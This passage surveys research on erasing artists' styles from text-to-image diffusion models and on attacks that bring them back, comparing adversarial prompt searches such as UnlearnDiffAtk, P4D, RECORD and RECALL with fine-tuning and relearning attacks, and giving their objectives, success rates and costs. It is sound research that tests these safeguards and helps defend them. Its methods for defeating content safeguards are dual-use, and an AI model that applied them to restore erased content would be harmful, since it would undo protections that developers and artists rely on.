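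In the earlier example with a single number, the correct value for a Van Gogh picture was 0.7. The original model predicted 0.7 with his name and 0.2 without a prompt, so the squared errors are 0 and 0.25, and the formula gives his name a probability of 56%. After ESD, the model predicts −0.3 with his name, so the error for his name rises to 1 and its probability falls to 32%. A real latent has 16,384 such numbers, and the differences add up.

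UnlearnDiffAtk starts from a target image in the erased style and searches for a prompt $c'$ that the erased model would assign to it with high probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\exp(-e(c'))$ gives

$$P(c'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(e(c'))\sum_{j}\exp(-e(c_j))},$$

where the sum now covers only the other descriptions. Nothing in that sum depends on $c'$, so the probability rises whenever $e(c')$ falls. The objective is therefore

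$$\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Zhang and colleagues reach the same objective through an upper bound, which they show to be tight when there are only two descriptions. The rearrangement holds for any number of descriptions. The idea of a classifier explains why a low error is a sensible goal, but the competing descriptions drop out of the objective, which is also the loss used in textual inversion. In practice, the two attacks differ in where they search. Textual inversion can move a vector anywhere, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk has to map its result back to existing tokens.

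P4D, short for Prompting4Debugging, appeared at about the same time and uses the original model as its guide. With $\theta^*$ for the original weights and $c$ for a prompt that names the artist, Zhang and colleagues give its objective as

$$\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c',t)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

P4D looks for a prompt that makes the erased model's prediction match what the original model predicts from the artist's name. Running the second model takes time. In the Van Gogh test, P4D took an average of 51 minutes per prompt, compared with 39 for UnlearnDiffAtk. Outsiders can use P4D on erased versions of Stable Diffusion because the original weights are public, but they couldn't use it if a company published only the erased version of its model.

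UnlearnDiffAtk needs a target image instead. In the main experiments these images came from the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the attack still depended on that model indirectly. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on ESD with images from version 2.1 and got slightly higher success rates, 34% by top-1 and 82% by top-3. The attack also worked with pictures from the internet, so the original model is convenient but not required.

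### The Van Gogh test

Zhang and colleagues attacked four erased models with 50 prompts for Van Gogh's style, following the set-up that Gandikota and colleagues used for ESD. Each prompt kept its own starting noise and guidance scale. They scored the pictures with the 129-class WikiArt classifier. The table gives the top-1 and then the top-3 attack success rates in per cent.

| Erased model | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
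|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 / 16 | 30 / 78 | 32 / 76 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10 / 32 | 54 / 90 | 56 / 90 |
| Concept Ablation | 12 / 52 | 68 / 94 | 77 / 92 |
| UCE | 62 / 78 | 98 / 100 | 94 / 100 |

Against ESD, the strongest of the four erasure methods, UnlearnDiffAtk raised the top-1 count from 1 of 50 prompts to 16, and the top-3 count from 8 to 38. These increases are too large to be explained by chance, but with only 50 prompts, the true top-1 rate under attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 46%. The 77% for Concept Ablation is probably a misprint, since 50 prompts can only give even percentages.

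Speed is the only reason from this test to prefer one attack over the other. Their top-1 rates differ by one prompt on ESD and on Forget-Me-Not, and P4D did better by two prompts on UCE.

For 22 of the ESD prompts, the classifier ranked Van Gogh second or third, so some of the resulting pictures may only resemble the work of a similar painter. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask people to rate them, although Pham and colleagues had done so for Concept Inversion.

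It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from optimisation, because any change to a prompt changes the picture, and some changes will bring back the style by luck. The only evidence comes from a test on explicit images, again with ESD. Prompts without an attack succeeded in 20% of cases and UnlearnDiffAtk in 76%, but random words reached 58% when Zhang and colleagues allowed 40 attempts per prompt, to match the 40 steps of the optimised attack. About two thirds of the gain therefore required no optimisation. Zhang and colleagues didn't report this control for Van Gogh, but if styles behave similarly, an ESD model is vulnerable to almost any change in the text around the artist's name, not just to a few carefully chosen tokens.

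### Why UCE failed without an attack

With UCE, the classifier ranked Van Gogh first for 31 of the 50 prompts before any attack. The attack succeeded on 16 of the remaining 19. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the high starting rate.

The prompts themselves may partly explain the result. Several are titles of famous paintings followed by the artist's name, such as "a wheatfield, with cypresses by vincent van gogh". Captions in the training data pair those titles with the paintings, so a title could produce the style by itself. UCE redirects the artist's name to a neutral concept and has no particular effect on the words "wheatfield" and "cypresses". The name's text embedding also depends on the words before it, so after a title it differs from the embedding the developer erased.

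This explanation is consistent with ESD scoring only 2% on the same titles, because the two edits change the name's effect differently. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the title alone raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.5, and that the effects of title and name add up. In a UCE model the name contributes nothing, so guidance at 7.5 gives $0.2+7.5\times0.3=2.45$, well over half of the original 3.95. In an ESD model the name subtracts 0.5, so the result is $0.2+7.5\times(0.3-0.5)=-1.3$. ESD can therefore cancel the style that comes from the title, while UCE leaves it in place. Concept Ablation fits the same pattern. Like UCE, it redirects the name to something neutral, and its top-3 rate without an attack was 52%, compared with 16% for ESD.

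The classifier may add to the effect. It learned from real paintings, so it may associate cypresses and wheat fields with Van Gogh, whatever the brushwork. ESD often changes what a picture shows as well as how it looks, so these subjects would make the classifier more likely to label a UCE model's pictures as Van Gogh, but not an ESD model's.

Painting titles are therefore a plausible partial cause, but these results can't establish that. A direct test would use the titles without Van Gogh's name, and his name with subjects he never painted. Until someone runs it, UCE's rate on this benchmark shouldn't be treated as a measure of its general performance. An artist whose individual works are little known would have no famous titles to evoke the style.

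### RECORD and RECALL

*On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduced RECORD, which, like P4D, searches for text using the original model as its guide. P4D adjusts continuous vectors and then moves to the nearest real tokens, which can lose much of the optimiser's progress. RECORD works with real tokens throughout, going through the prompt position by position and comparing candidate replacements by their actual loss.

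In the researchers' Van Gogh test, RECORD raised the success rate on ESD from 3.4% to 64.0%, while UnlearnDiffAtk reached only 5.4%. On UCE, the rate rose from 52.8% without an attack to 97.6% with RECORD. A zero-shot classifier based on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which needs no training on labelled paintings, judged the pictures. UCE's high rate on ordinary prompts is therefore not specific to the WikiArt classifier.

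RECALL leaves the text alone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, make use of the fact that Stable Diffusion can start from a picture as well as a prompt. The attack needs one reference image in the erased style. It begins with a mixture of that image and random noise, then adjusts the mixture until the erased model's noise estimates for it match those for the reference:

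$$\min_{z_{\text{adv}}}\ \lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{ref},t},c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{adv},t},c,t)\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $z_{\text{ref},t}$ and $z_{\text{adv},t}$ are the noisy latents of the reference image and the adjusted image, and $c$ is the unchanged prompt. The user then supplies the finished image with the prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested ten erasure methods with the 50 prompts and the style classifier from Zhang and colleagues. These are some of their success rates for Van Gogh, in per cent:

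| Input | ESD | UCE | Average of ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 26 | 98 | 59.6 |
| Prompt and unaltered reference image | 10 | 74 | 37.2 |
| Concept Inversion | 78 | 98 | 77.2 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 96 | 100 | 97.2 |
| RECALL | 92 | 100 | 97.4 |

For Van Gogh's style, RECALL was no more successful than UnlearnDiffAtk. Their average success rates differed by one picture in 500, and RECALL did slightly worse on ESD. RECALL was faster, taking about 65 seconds per attack compared with 140 for UnlearnDiffAtk, averaged over several kinds of concept. Its pictures also matched their prompts better, because the prompts contained no stray tokens. On ESD, the CLIP score was 35.9 for RECALL and 29.2 for UnlearnDiffAtk.

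The 35.9 is higher than the 34.0 that Liu and colleagues measured for the original model, which suggests that the adjusted image adds information of its own to the result. If so, a success with RECALL is weaker evidence about the erased model than a success with three tokens, since a latent can hold much of a particular picture. Simple copying is unlikely, though, because the reference image without a prompt never produced a picture that the classifier recognised as a Van Gogh, and adding the unaltered image to the prompt lowered the success rate.

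More surprisingly, UnlearnDiffAtk's typed tokens did better on ESD than Concept Inversion's learned vector, although the vector is far less constrained. This is probably because UnlearnDiffAtk finds new tokens for every prompt and its starting noise, whereas Concept Inversion uses the same vector for all 50 prompts. Someone who wants to make many pictures in a style may still prefer a single reusable vector.

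### One attack, four success rates

In September 2026 *Concept Score Relearning*, which mainly presents a fine-tuning attack, tested UnlearnDiffAtk on a model from which ESD had erased Van Gogh's style. The top-3 success rate was 8%, compared with 76% in the original UnlearnDiffAtk paper. Four studies have now applied the same attack to the same erasure method, artist and base model. The last column shows the best result for an attack that uses the original model to guide its prompt search.

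| Study | Judge | No attack (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | Guided by original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | WikiArt classifier, top-3 | 16 | 76 | 78 (P4D) |
| *Concept Score Relearning* | WikiArt classifier, top-3 | 4 | 8 | 30 (P4D) |
| Beerens and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 64 (RECORD) |
| Liu and colleagues | WikiArt classifier | 26 | 96 | 88 (P4D) |

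The attack added two percentage points in one study and 70 in another. The classifier can't fully explain this difference, because the first two studies used the same classifier and both counted its top three predictions.

Those two studies have much else in common. *Concept Score Relearning* ran the attack's official code on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 prompts, but the prompts came from the developers of another erasure method, ConceptPrune, and the ESD model came from a newer version of the training code. This model was harder to attack from the start, with a top-3 rate of 4% on ordinary prompts instead of 16%. *ActErase*, using the same classifier, had found 68% for its ESD model without any attack. Models described as "ESD with Van Gogh erased" evidently differ greatly in how thoroughly they suppress the style.

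The studies also count successes differently. Zhang and colleagues add the prompts that worked before the attack to those that worked only afterwards, so an attack can never lower their success rate. In *Concept Score Relearning*, UnlearnDiffAtk lowered the rate from 12% to 4% on a model edited with EraseAnything, which is possible only if prompts that worked before the attack but not after it count as failures. On ESD, this difference in counting can explain at most four percentage points of the gap between the studies' results. The number of attempts may matter more. *Concept Score Relearning* generates one image per prompt for its evaluation. If the original experiments checked the image after each of the 40 steps and stopped at the first success, as the budget for random words suggests, every prompt had up to 40 chances to succeed.

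A simple fault in the newer experiment is unlikely, because the attack worked there for another painter, raising the top-3 rate from 6% to 40% on an ESD model without Picasso's style. P4D's 30% for Van Gogh also shows that the new ESD model was vulnerable. The gap between the two attacks is still puzzling, because they performed almost identically for Zhang and colleagues. Beerens and colleagues saw a similar gap between UnlearnDiffAtk and RECORD. Guidance from the original model may help most when the style is deeply suppressed and a single target image gives too weak a signal, but there is too little data to confirm this. Separating the causes would require testing both ESD models on both lists of prompts with the same counting rule.

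Until then, comparisons within a study are more reliable than any single percentage. The disagreement matters most when developers cite a low UnlearnDiffAtk success rate as proof that their own method is robust. An 8% rate could mean that the edit is robust or that the attack works poorly in that set-up. Readers can't tell which unless the same experiment also shows the attack succeeding on an ordinary erased model.

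Another limitation of all four studies is their choice of Van Gogh as a test artist. Classifiers recognize his style well, and the training data contain many captioned reproductions of his paintings. Neither is true of the illustrators most likely to request erasure, so success rates for Van Gogh may not apply to them. Even the results for Picasso differ sharply from those for Van Gogh in *Concept Score Relearning*.

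### Using a prompt on another model

UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D and RECORD need the erased model's weights to find a prompt, because the optimiser has to measure how each change in the text affects the model's predictions. RECALL needs the weights to adjust its image. Someone without the weights can then use the resulting text or image. A developer who publishes an erased model and also runs it on a website therefore gives attackers a copy they can use to prepare prompts for the site.

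It is less certain how well such prompts work with other settings or on other models. Zhang and colleagues fitted each one to a particular prompt, starting noise and guidance scale, so a website that picks the starting noise at random may not reproduce the result. They tested transfer between models only for explicit images. Prompts found on an ESD model worked less well on models built from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 than on those built from version 1.4. The later versions have a different text encoder, so the same tokens produce different embeddings.

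For styles, the best evidence comes from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that doesn't use the erased model. It searches for text whose embedding, in the original model's encoder, is shifted toward the erased concept. Most of the methods discussed so far leave the encoder unchanged, so the text has the same embedding in the erased model. In *Concept Score Relearning*, these prompts raised the top-3 rate for Van Gogh on ESD from 4% to 18%, more than UnlearnDiffAtk achieved with full access to the weights. For Picasso, the rate rose from 6% to 70%, and it also reached 70% or more on two other erased models. But on the EraseAnything model, the rate for Van Gogh fell from 12% to 8%. So withholding the erased weights offers limited protection if the original encoder is public, as Stable Diffusion's is.

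A website can also reject prompts that contain the artist's name, a defence these tests leave out. Such a filter would stop UnlearnDiffAtk and RECALL as these studies ran them, because both attacks keep the original prompt, including the name. An attacker could start from a prompt without the name, but the published Van Gogh rates don't show how often that would work. The filter doesn't protect a model with open weights, because users can run the model without it.

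## Fine-tuning after erasure: how quickly a style returns

Some users fine-tune an erased model to recover the style, while others do it for unrelated reasons, such as generating pictures of their dog. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, whereas learned words and adversarial prompts do not, so an erasure that withstands those two methods may still fail after fine-tuning.

### Running the erasure backwards

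Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD or UCE had erased the styles of Picasso, Van Gogh, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio. They deliberately chose simple methods because they wanted to test whether the edits were reversible rather than build the strongest possible attack.

One method is 500 steps of ordinary DreamBooth on a few pictures in the erased style. The other method, ESD-Attack, uses ESD's own objective with the sign reversed. It trains the attention layers for about 200 steps towards the target

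$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon(z_t,c^*,t)+\gamma\left[\epsilon(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon(z_t,t)\right],$$

where $c$ is the concept to restore, $c^*$ is a broader one (such as "building" for "church"), and $\gamma$ sets the strength. ESD subtracts the change that the artist's name makes to the prediction, and this target adds it back.

Liu and Zhang don't make clear which model supplies the predictions in the target, but the earlier single-number example suggests it was the original. In that example, the name raised the original model's prediction by 0.5 and lowered the ESD model's by 0.5, so adding the ESD model's own difference would push the picture even further from the style. In a UCE model the name makes almost no difference, so there would be almost nothing to add. The attack restored styles in both kinds of model, which makes sense only if the original model supplied the predictions.

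The table shows the average CLIP similarity between the pictures and a phrase such as "a Van Gogh-style painting".

| Erasure method | Original | Erased | After ESD-Attack | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.219 | 0.093 | 0.217 | 0.666 |
| UCE | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.259 | 0.459 |

The first two UCE figures are the means of the five artists' scores. The paper prints 0.245 and 0.115, which don't match those scores.

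ESD-Attack brought the CLIP scores of all five artists in the ESD models back to within 0.012 of their original values. By this measure, the artists' names had their old effect on the pictures again, though CLIP misses much of the brushwork.

The DreamBooth scores are harder to believe. Caravaggio's rose to 0.971, compared with 0.226 for the original model. In the UCE tests described earlier, pictures made from everyday captions scored about 31 out of 100 on a version of this scale, so 0.971 is roughly three times the normal score for a picture and its own caption. A different calculation or an error is more likely than a model that imitates Caravaggio four times as well as the original did. Liu and Zhang's results for ten everyday objects are more plausible. DreamBooth brought recognition by an ordinary image classifier back to 47% for the ESD models, compared with 75% for the original.

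The attacks are cheap. On a single consumer graphics card, restoring one erased object took about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with ESD-Attack.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the edits suppress concepts without removing the underlying ability. They support this with a formal proposition that treats a concept as still present if a small change to the weights lets the model generate it again. That definition is too broad to show that the ability survived the edit. If brief fine-tuning can teach a model an unfamiliar artist's style, the definition implies that the model already contained that style. Their experiments don't rule out relearning either, because both attacks supply the style from outside the edited model. DreamBooth takes it from the training pictures, and ESD-Attack takes it from the original model's predictions.

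### Pulling the erased model back towards the original

The attack in *Concept Score Relearning*, from September 2026, is a close relative of ESD-Attack. The original model first draws 40 pictures from the artist's name. At each training step, the program adds noise to one of them and runs the original model on it, both with and without the name. It then trains the erased model's prediction for the name to match the target

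$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)+\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right].$$

This is the ESD target with a plus sign instead of a minus. With $\eta=1$, the target is the original model's prediction for the name, which is 0.7 in the example. The default is $\eta=3$, which gives $0.2+3\times0.5=1.7$.

If training reached that value exactly, the model would overshoot the original. At a guidance scale of 7.5, it would produce $0.2+7.5\times1.5=11.45$, which the original model would reach only at a scale of 22.5. Training may well stop short of the target, but a relearned model could still exaggerate the style. A high success rate therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning has restored the model's original behavior.

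On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack trains the whole U-Net for 500 steps, half as many as ESD needs to erase a style. The researchers tested the attack on ESD, EraseAnything and ConceptPrune. EraseAnything trains a LoRA to suppress the concept, and the researchers had to adapt and simplify it because it was built for another model, FLUX. ConceptPrune removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the concept, without any training.

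The table shows top-3 success rates in per cent, with 50 prompts per artist. For comparison, it includes the best result among three attacks that only change the prompt: UnlearnDiffAtk, P4D and Ring-A-Bell.

| Artist and test | ESD | EraseAnything | ConceptPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, no attack | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Van Gogh, best prompt attack | 30 | 36 | 22 |
| Van Gogh, relearning | 36 | 76 | 34 |
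| Picasso, no attack | 6 | 16 | 26 |
| Picasso, best prompt attack | 70 | 82 | 70 |
| Picasso, relearning | 84 | 96 | 76 |

Relearning beat the prompt attacks in every column, but often only slightly. For Van Gogh on the ESD model, it succeeded on only three more prompts than P4D, even though it could change every weight in the U-Net. Its main advantage is convenience. After about 2.4 minutes of training on one A100 GPU, the artist's name works in any prompt, while the prompt attacks need up to 52 minutes for each prompt.

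ESD and ConceptPrune seem to have held back part of the style, at least for 500 steps, but how much is hard to judge because the main results don't give the original model's success rate on the same prompts. If the classifier recognised Van Gogh in only 40% of the original model's pictures, 36% would be nearly a full recovery. The original rate was probably higher, since the classifier recognised Van Gogh in 76% of EraseAnything's pictures from these prompts.

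The researchers also asked 20 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how clearly the erased concept had returned. The average was 4.62 for Concept Score Relearning and 4.52 for ReFLUX, an older attack that trains a LoRA on pictures of the concept. People evidently see the recovered concepts. But the 20 comparisons covered five kinds of concept, two models and two erasure methods, so probably only four involved an artist's style.

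### The same attack on FLUX

FLUX.1-dev, released by Black Forest Labs in 2024, uses a transformer instead of a U-Net and predicts velocity instead of noise. If the noisy latent is $z_s=(1-s)z_0+s\epsilon$, the velocity is $\epsilon-z_0$, the direction from the clean picture to the noise. An artist's name changes this estimate too, so the formula for the target still works with velocities in place of noise estimates.

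FLUX is so large that the original and the erased model don't fit into the GPU's memory together during training. The program therefore computes 480 targets in advance, twelve from each of the 40 pictures, and then unloads the original. Each of the 200 training steps uses one stored target, so more than half of the targets go unused. Training updates 2.5 billion weights in the attention layers, 21% of the transformer, and takes about five minutes on an A100.

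| Artist | ESD | EraseAnything | ConceptPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0 → 12 | 2 → 36 | 14 → 18 |
| Picasso | 12 → 44 | 12 → 90 | 10 → 86 |

These figures are again top-3 rates in per cent, before and after relearning. Picasso's style returned as readily as on Stable Diffusion in two of the three cases, while Van Gogh's barely returned in two of them. UnlearnDiffAtk reached 14% for Van Gogh on the ESD model, slightly better than relearning.

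The low Van Gogh figures may have little to do with the edits. The classifier never ranked either painter first for pictures from the unedited FLUX, which is why the researchers report only top-3 rates. FLUX may imitate Van Gogh weakly, or in a way that a classifier trained on real paintings doesn't recognise. In either case, even a complete recovery would score low. ConceptPrune's increase from 14% to 18%, or two pictures out of 50, therefore can't show that the edit resisted the attack.

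### A hundred steps with a LoRA

In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked how Van Gogh's style returned during training. They took Stable Diffusion 1.4 models edited with six erasure methods, kept those models' weights fixed, and trained a rank-4 LoRA in the U-Net's attention layers. This LoRA has about 800,000 parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the U-Net.

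The original model generated the training set of 2,000 Van Gogh images, ten for each of 200 prompts. Training took 100 steps with one image per step, so each run used at most 100 of the 2,000 images.

Li and colleagues measured the share of test images without the style. They kept only prompts for which the original model produced a recognisable Van Gogh five times out of five, so the original model's share was zero. This gives the test a clear end point, which the main results of *Concept Score Relearning* lack.

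| Erasure method | Free of the style before training (%) | After 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | 99 | 0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 92 | 72.5 |
| ESD | 90 | 1.5 to 18.5 |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5 | 1.5 to 18.5 |
| SPM | 53.5 | 1.5 to 18.5 |
| UCE | 43.5 | 1.5 to 18.5 |

For the last four methods, the study gives only the range. SPM adds small adapters to the model. CeFlune, Li and colleagues' own method, trains only layers that respond to the concept's name.

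CeFlune had the strongest erasure before fine-tuning but ended up with the weakest. Its share of style-free images fell to 6.5% after only 50 steps. An edit's success on ordinary prompts is evidently a poor predictor of how long it will survive training. Li and colleagues suggest that quick reversal could be useful if the reason for an erasure no longer applies.

The test counts the style as present if the classifier ranks Van Gogh in its top ten out of 129 options, which is more lenient than the top-3 rule. A picture in a related painter's style could easily pass. But 90% of the ESD model's pictures failed the same test before training, so leniency alone can't explain why that share fell so sharply afterwards.

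AdvUnlearn's much better result may depend on which part of the model the LoRA changed. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts and leaves the U-Net unchanged. The LoRA changed only the U-Net, so AdvUnlearn's edit stayed intact and the U-Net had to learn to draw in Van Gogh's style from altered text embeddings. A user with the weights could undo the edit without any training by restoring the original text encoder. The 72.5% therefore measures resistance to this particular LoRA and is a poor guide to how well AdvUnlearn protects a published model.

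### Relearning or learning something new?

None of these tests included a model that had never had the style, so they can't show whether a hundred steps is too few to learn a painter's style from nothing. Ren and colleagues' image model, described earlier, was trained almost entirely on photographs, yet it learned painters' styles with a LoRA and a few dozen pictures.

The best comparison would again be a model trained on an ordinary range of art without Van Gogh's work. Researchers could train the same LoRA on both models, with the same pictures in the same order, and check every ten steps whether the erased model learns the style sooner.

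With fewer resources, researchers could instead train the erased model on artists whom the original model can't imitate and on erased artists, then compare the learning curves. They would need a fair number of artists in each group, because some styles are harder to learn than others.

Researchers could also fine-tune the model on only part of an artist's work, such as Van Gogh's portraits. A model learning his style for the first time might carry the thick brushstrokes over to other subjects, but nothing in the portraits would particularly lead it to produce a night sky full of swirls. If the swirls came back too, they must have come from what the model had learned before the erasure.

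Unrelated pictures, such as photographs of a dog, contain no information about Van Gogh. If his style returns after fine-tuning on them, the model must still have had the ability to produce it.

### Styles that return by accident

*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) calls this accidental return concept resurgence. Its figures are for celebrities, whom the researchers erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with MACE, ten at a time. The paper reports 12% resurgence after 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 images, and 16% after 1,000 steps on 50 images. In another example, the researchers erased cars and fine-tuned the model, and cars then appeared in response to the prompt "A photo of an airplane". Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by George and others that also found erased concepts returning after fine-tuning on unrelated data.

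For artists' styles, the most detailed evidence comes from *Erased but Recoverable*, published in November 2026. The researchers erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, then used four photographs to teach each erased model to draw a particular dog. They ran this training for 200 steps with each of three techniques: DreamBooth, a LoRA, and Custom Diffusion, which changes only the key and value matrices in cross-attention. Two of the seven erasure methods, ResAlign and SHACE, were designed to survive such training.

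ResAlign simulates a user's fine-tuning during erasure. It looks for weights $\theta$ from which the concept stays suppressed even after the user has trained them into new weights $\theta'$. Working this out exactly would mean tracing the effect of every weight through hundreds of training steps. ResAlign avoids this by using a mathematical tool called a Moreau envelope, which treats the fine-tuned weights as the solution to a single problem:

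$$\theta'=\arg\min_{\vartheta}\left[L_{\text{user}}(\vartheta)+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\vartheta-\theta\rVert_2^2\right].$$

The first term is the user's training loss, and the second keeps the result close to the starting point. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\theta'=\theta-\gamma\nabla L_{\text{user}}(\theta')$. This equation shows how a change in $\theta$ affects $\theta'$ without recording the steps in between. ResAlign repeats the simulation for several fine-tuning set-ups. *Erased but Recoverable* objects that ResAlign may therefore adapt less well to set-ups it has not simulated.

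SHACE, the paper's own method, controls which weights the edit may change. Each cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion 1.5 consists of eight parallel units, called attention heads, which have their own queries, keys and values. To find heads that fine-tuning tends to leave alone, the researchers trained the original model on a dog, a cat, a backpack, a toy car and a flower. They saved checkpoints between 200 and 1,000 steps, and for each head they extracted the eight main directions of its output before training, $U_0$, and at each checkpoint, $U$. The similarity

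$$\text{Sim}=\frac{\lVert U_0^TU\rVert_F^2}{8}$$

is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are completely at right angles. The researchers also measured how much the strength of each head's output changed, on a scale that treats doubling and halving alike. A head gets a high score if its directions stay similar and its strength stays steady, even in the least favourable run.

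SHACE freezes the 30 highest-scoring of the 128 cross-attention heads and erases the concept by training only the other weights, using a version of ESD's objective. The idea is that fine-tuning preserves and reuses stable heads, so an edit stored in them is easier to undo.

The table shows success rates for Van Gogh in per cent, first with ordinary prompts and then with UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
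|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 / 16 | 8 / 26 | 6 / 26 | 10 / 28 |
| UCE | 2 / 28 | 2 / 26 | 6 / 30 | 4 / 30 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 32 / 82 | 40 / 82 | 42 / 76 | 34 / 84 |
| SPM | 42 / 90 | 50 / 90 | 50 / 90 | 50 / 90 |
| Co-Erasing | 2 / 20 | 8 / 20 | 10 / 26 | 8 / 20 |
| ResAlign | 8 / 16 | 10 / 18 | 8 / 22 | 8 / 20 |
| SHACE | 0 / 10 | 4 / 20 | 6 / 20 | 0 / 20 |

Co-Erasing uses images as well as text to define the concept.

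With ordinary prompts, no rate rose by more than ten percentage points. Each test probably used 50 prompts, since all the rates are multiples of two, so ten points would be five pictures, and a single increase of that size could be chance. But the rate rose in 17 of the 21 combinations of erasure method and fine-tuning, and fell in none. These results are not independent, because all three fine-tuned versions share one starting measurement, but the pattern suggests that a little of the style returns. The effect was larger for an erased object, a gun, where the ESD model's rate rose from 2% to 24% after DreamBooth.

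Fine-tuning can also make an erased model easier to attack while its ordinary pictures change little. The P4D attack's success rate on the ESD model rose from 26% to 58% after DreamBooth fine-tuning, but only to 28% after the LoRA and 32% after Custom Diffusion.

UCE's results were the most stable, even though it wasn't designed to resist fine-tuning. Its rates never changed by more than four points under any of the three measures, including P4D, while SHACE's rose by up to 12 points and ResAlign's by up to eight. SHACE still had the lowest rates in most of the tests, mainly because its rates started lower. The paper's claim that SHACE suppresses the style more consistently than ResAlign is therefore better supported by the final rates than by how much the rates changed.

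UCE's 2% before fine-tuning is surprising because Zhang and colleagues had found 62% with the same kind of prompt, such as "The Red Vineyard by Vincent van Gogh". Painting titles may have contributed to the higher figure, but they can't fully explain it because both studies used them. The base model and the edit settings probably matter too.

### Do stable heads explain it?

The evidence for this explanation comes from comparing fine-tuned erased models with the original. The outputs of the stable heads were closer to the original's than those of other heads, which the researchers interpret as a return to the original state. But the erasure may have changed the stable heads less in the first place, so their closeness after fine-tuning doesn't show that they moved back.

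Another experiment on the gun raises more serious doubts. Besides SHACE, the researchers tested versions that froze 30 random heads, the 30 least stable heads, or none. The table shows percentage success rates before and after DreamBooth training on the dog.

| Heads frozen during erasure | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 34 | 4 → 44 |
| 30 random heads | 2 → 4 | 34 → 42 |
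| 30 least stable heads | 0 → 4 | 28 → 38 |
| 30 most stable heads (SHACE) | 0 → 6 | 10 → 16 |

Freezing some heads clearly helped, but for ordinary prompts it made almost no difference which ones. If edits failed because they relied on stable heads, freezing the least stable heads should have given little protection. SHACE had much lower rates with UnlearnDiffAtk, but most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning, and the rates then rose by similar amounts for all three sets of frozen heads. Stability seems to affect how well the edit withstands adversarial prompts more than how long it lasts. Limiting the number of heads that erasure can change may make it last longer, whichever heads they are.

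The main test also gives SHACE an advantage, because the researchers chose the heads partly by training on a dog with the same three fine-tuning methods they later used for testing. SHACE's rates remained low with two other fine-tuning methods and two other subjects, a person and a vase, but all these additional tests concerned the gun.

None of these subjects is a painting. Many people fine-tune image models to learn another illustrator's style. This may bring back an erased style much more than fine-tuning on photographs of a dog does, because paintings share brushwork, colours and outlines. A developer who wants to know whether hobbyists' fine-tuning will restore an erased style would need to test this case.

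Accidental return is also far weaker than deliberate relearning. After 200 LoRA steps on the dog, the classifier recognised Van Gogh in 6% of the ESD model's pictures. After Li and colleagues' 100 steps on Van Gogh images, the figure was above 80%. The two studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion and probably different rules for counting, but the gap is too large for these differences to be the main reason. Most of the rapid return depends on training pictures that show the style, rather than on further training alone.

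Preventing a style from returning by accident doesn't solve the harder problem of stopping users who deliberately restore it. *Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges that SHACE, like other weight-editing methods, has no general guarantee against a user who trains directly on the erased concept.

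## Looking inside erased models for what remains

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a style that appears afterwards may be newly learned. Lu and colleagues kept the weights fixed and tried to bring erased concepts back with several other tests, which they call probes. Most of these leave the prompt unchanged. The group includes Gandikota and David Bau, who helped to develop ESD, and Pham, Hegde and Cohen, who introduced Concept Inversion. Their study, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, covers seven erasure methods, ten kinds of object and three painters' styles.

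### Two accounts of erasure

Bayes' rule, which also underlies ESD, splits the effect of a prompt $c$ on a picture $x$ into two parts:

$$\nabla\log P(x\mid c)=\nabla\log P(x)+\nabla\log P(c\mid x).$$

The first part pulls the output towards pictures the model tends to draw regardless of the prompt, and the second pulls it towards pictures that fit the artist's name.

In guidance-based avoidance, the edit disrupts the guidance from the artist's name, so the name no longer leads to the style. $P(x)$ stays about the same for pictures in that style, so other ways of reaching them should still work. In destruction-based removal, the edit lowers $P(x)$ for those pictures. The name may still guide the model toward the style, but the model then produces the closest image it still can. ESD's derivation describes destruction-based removal, but its training changes only the prediction for the name.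 Lu and colleagues classify both ESD and UCE as guidance-based avoidance.

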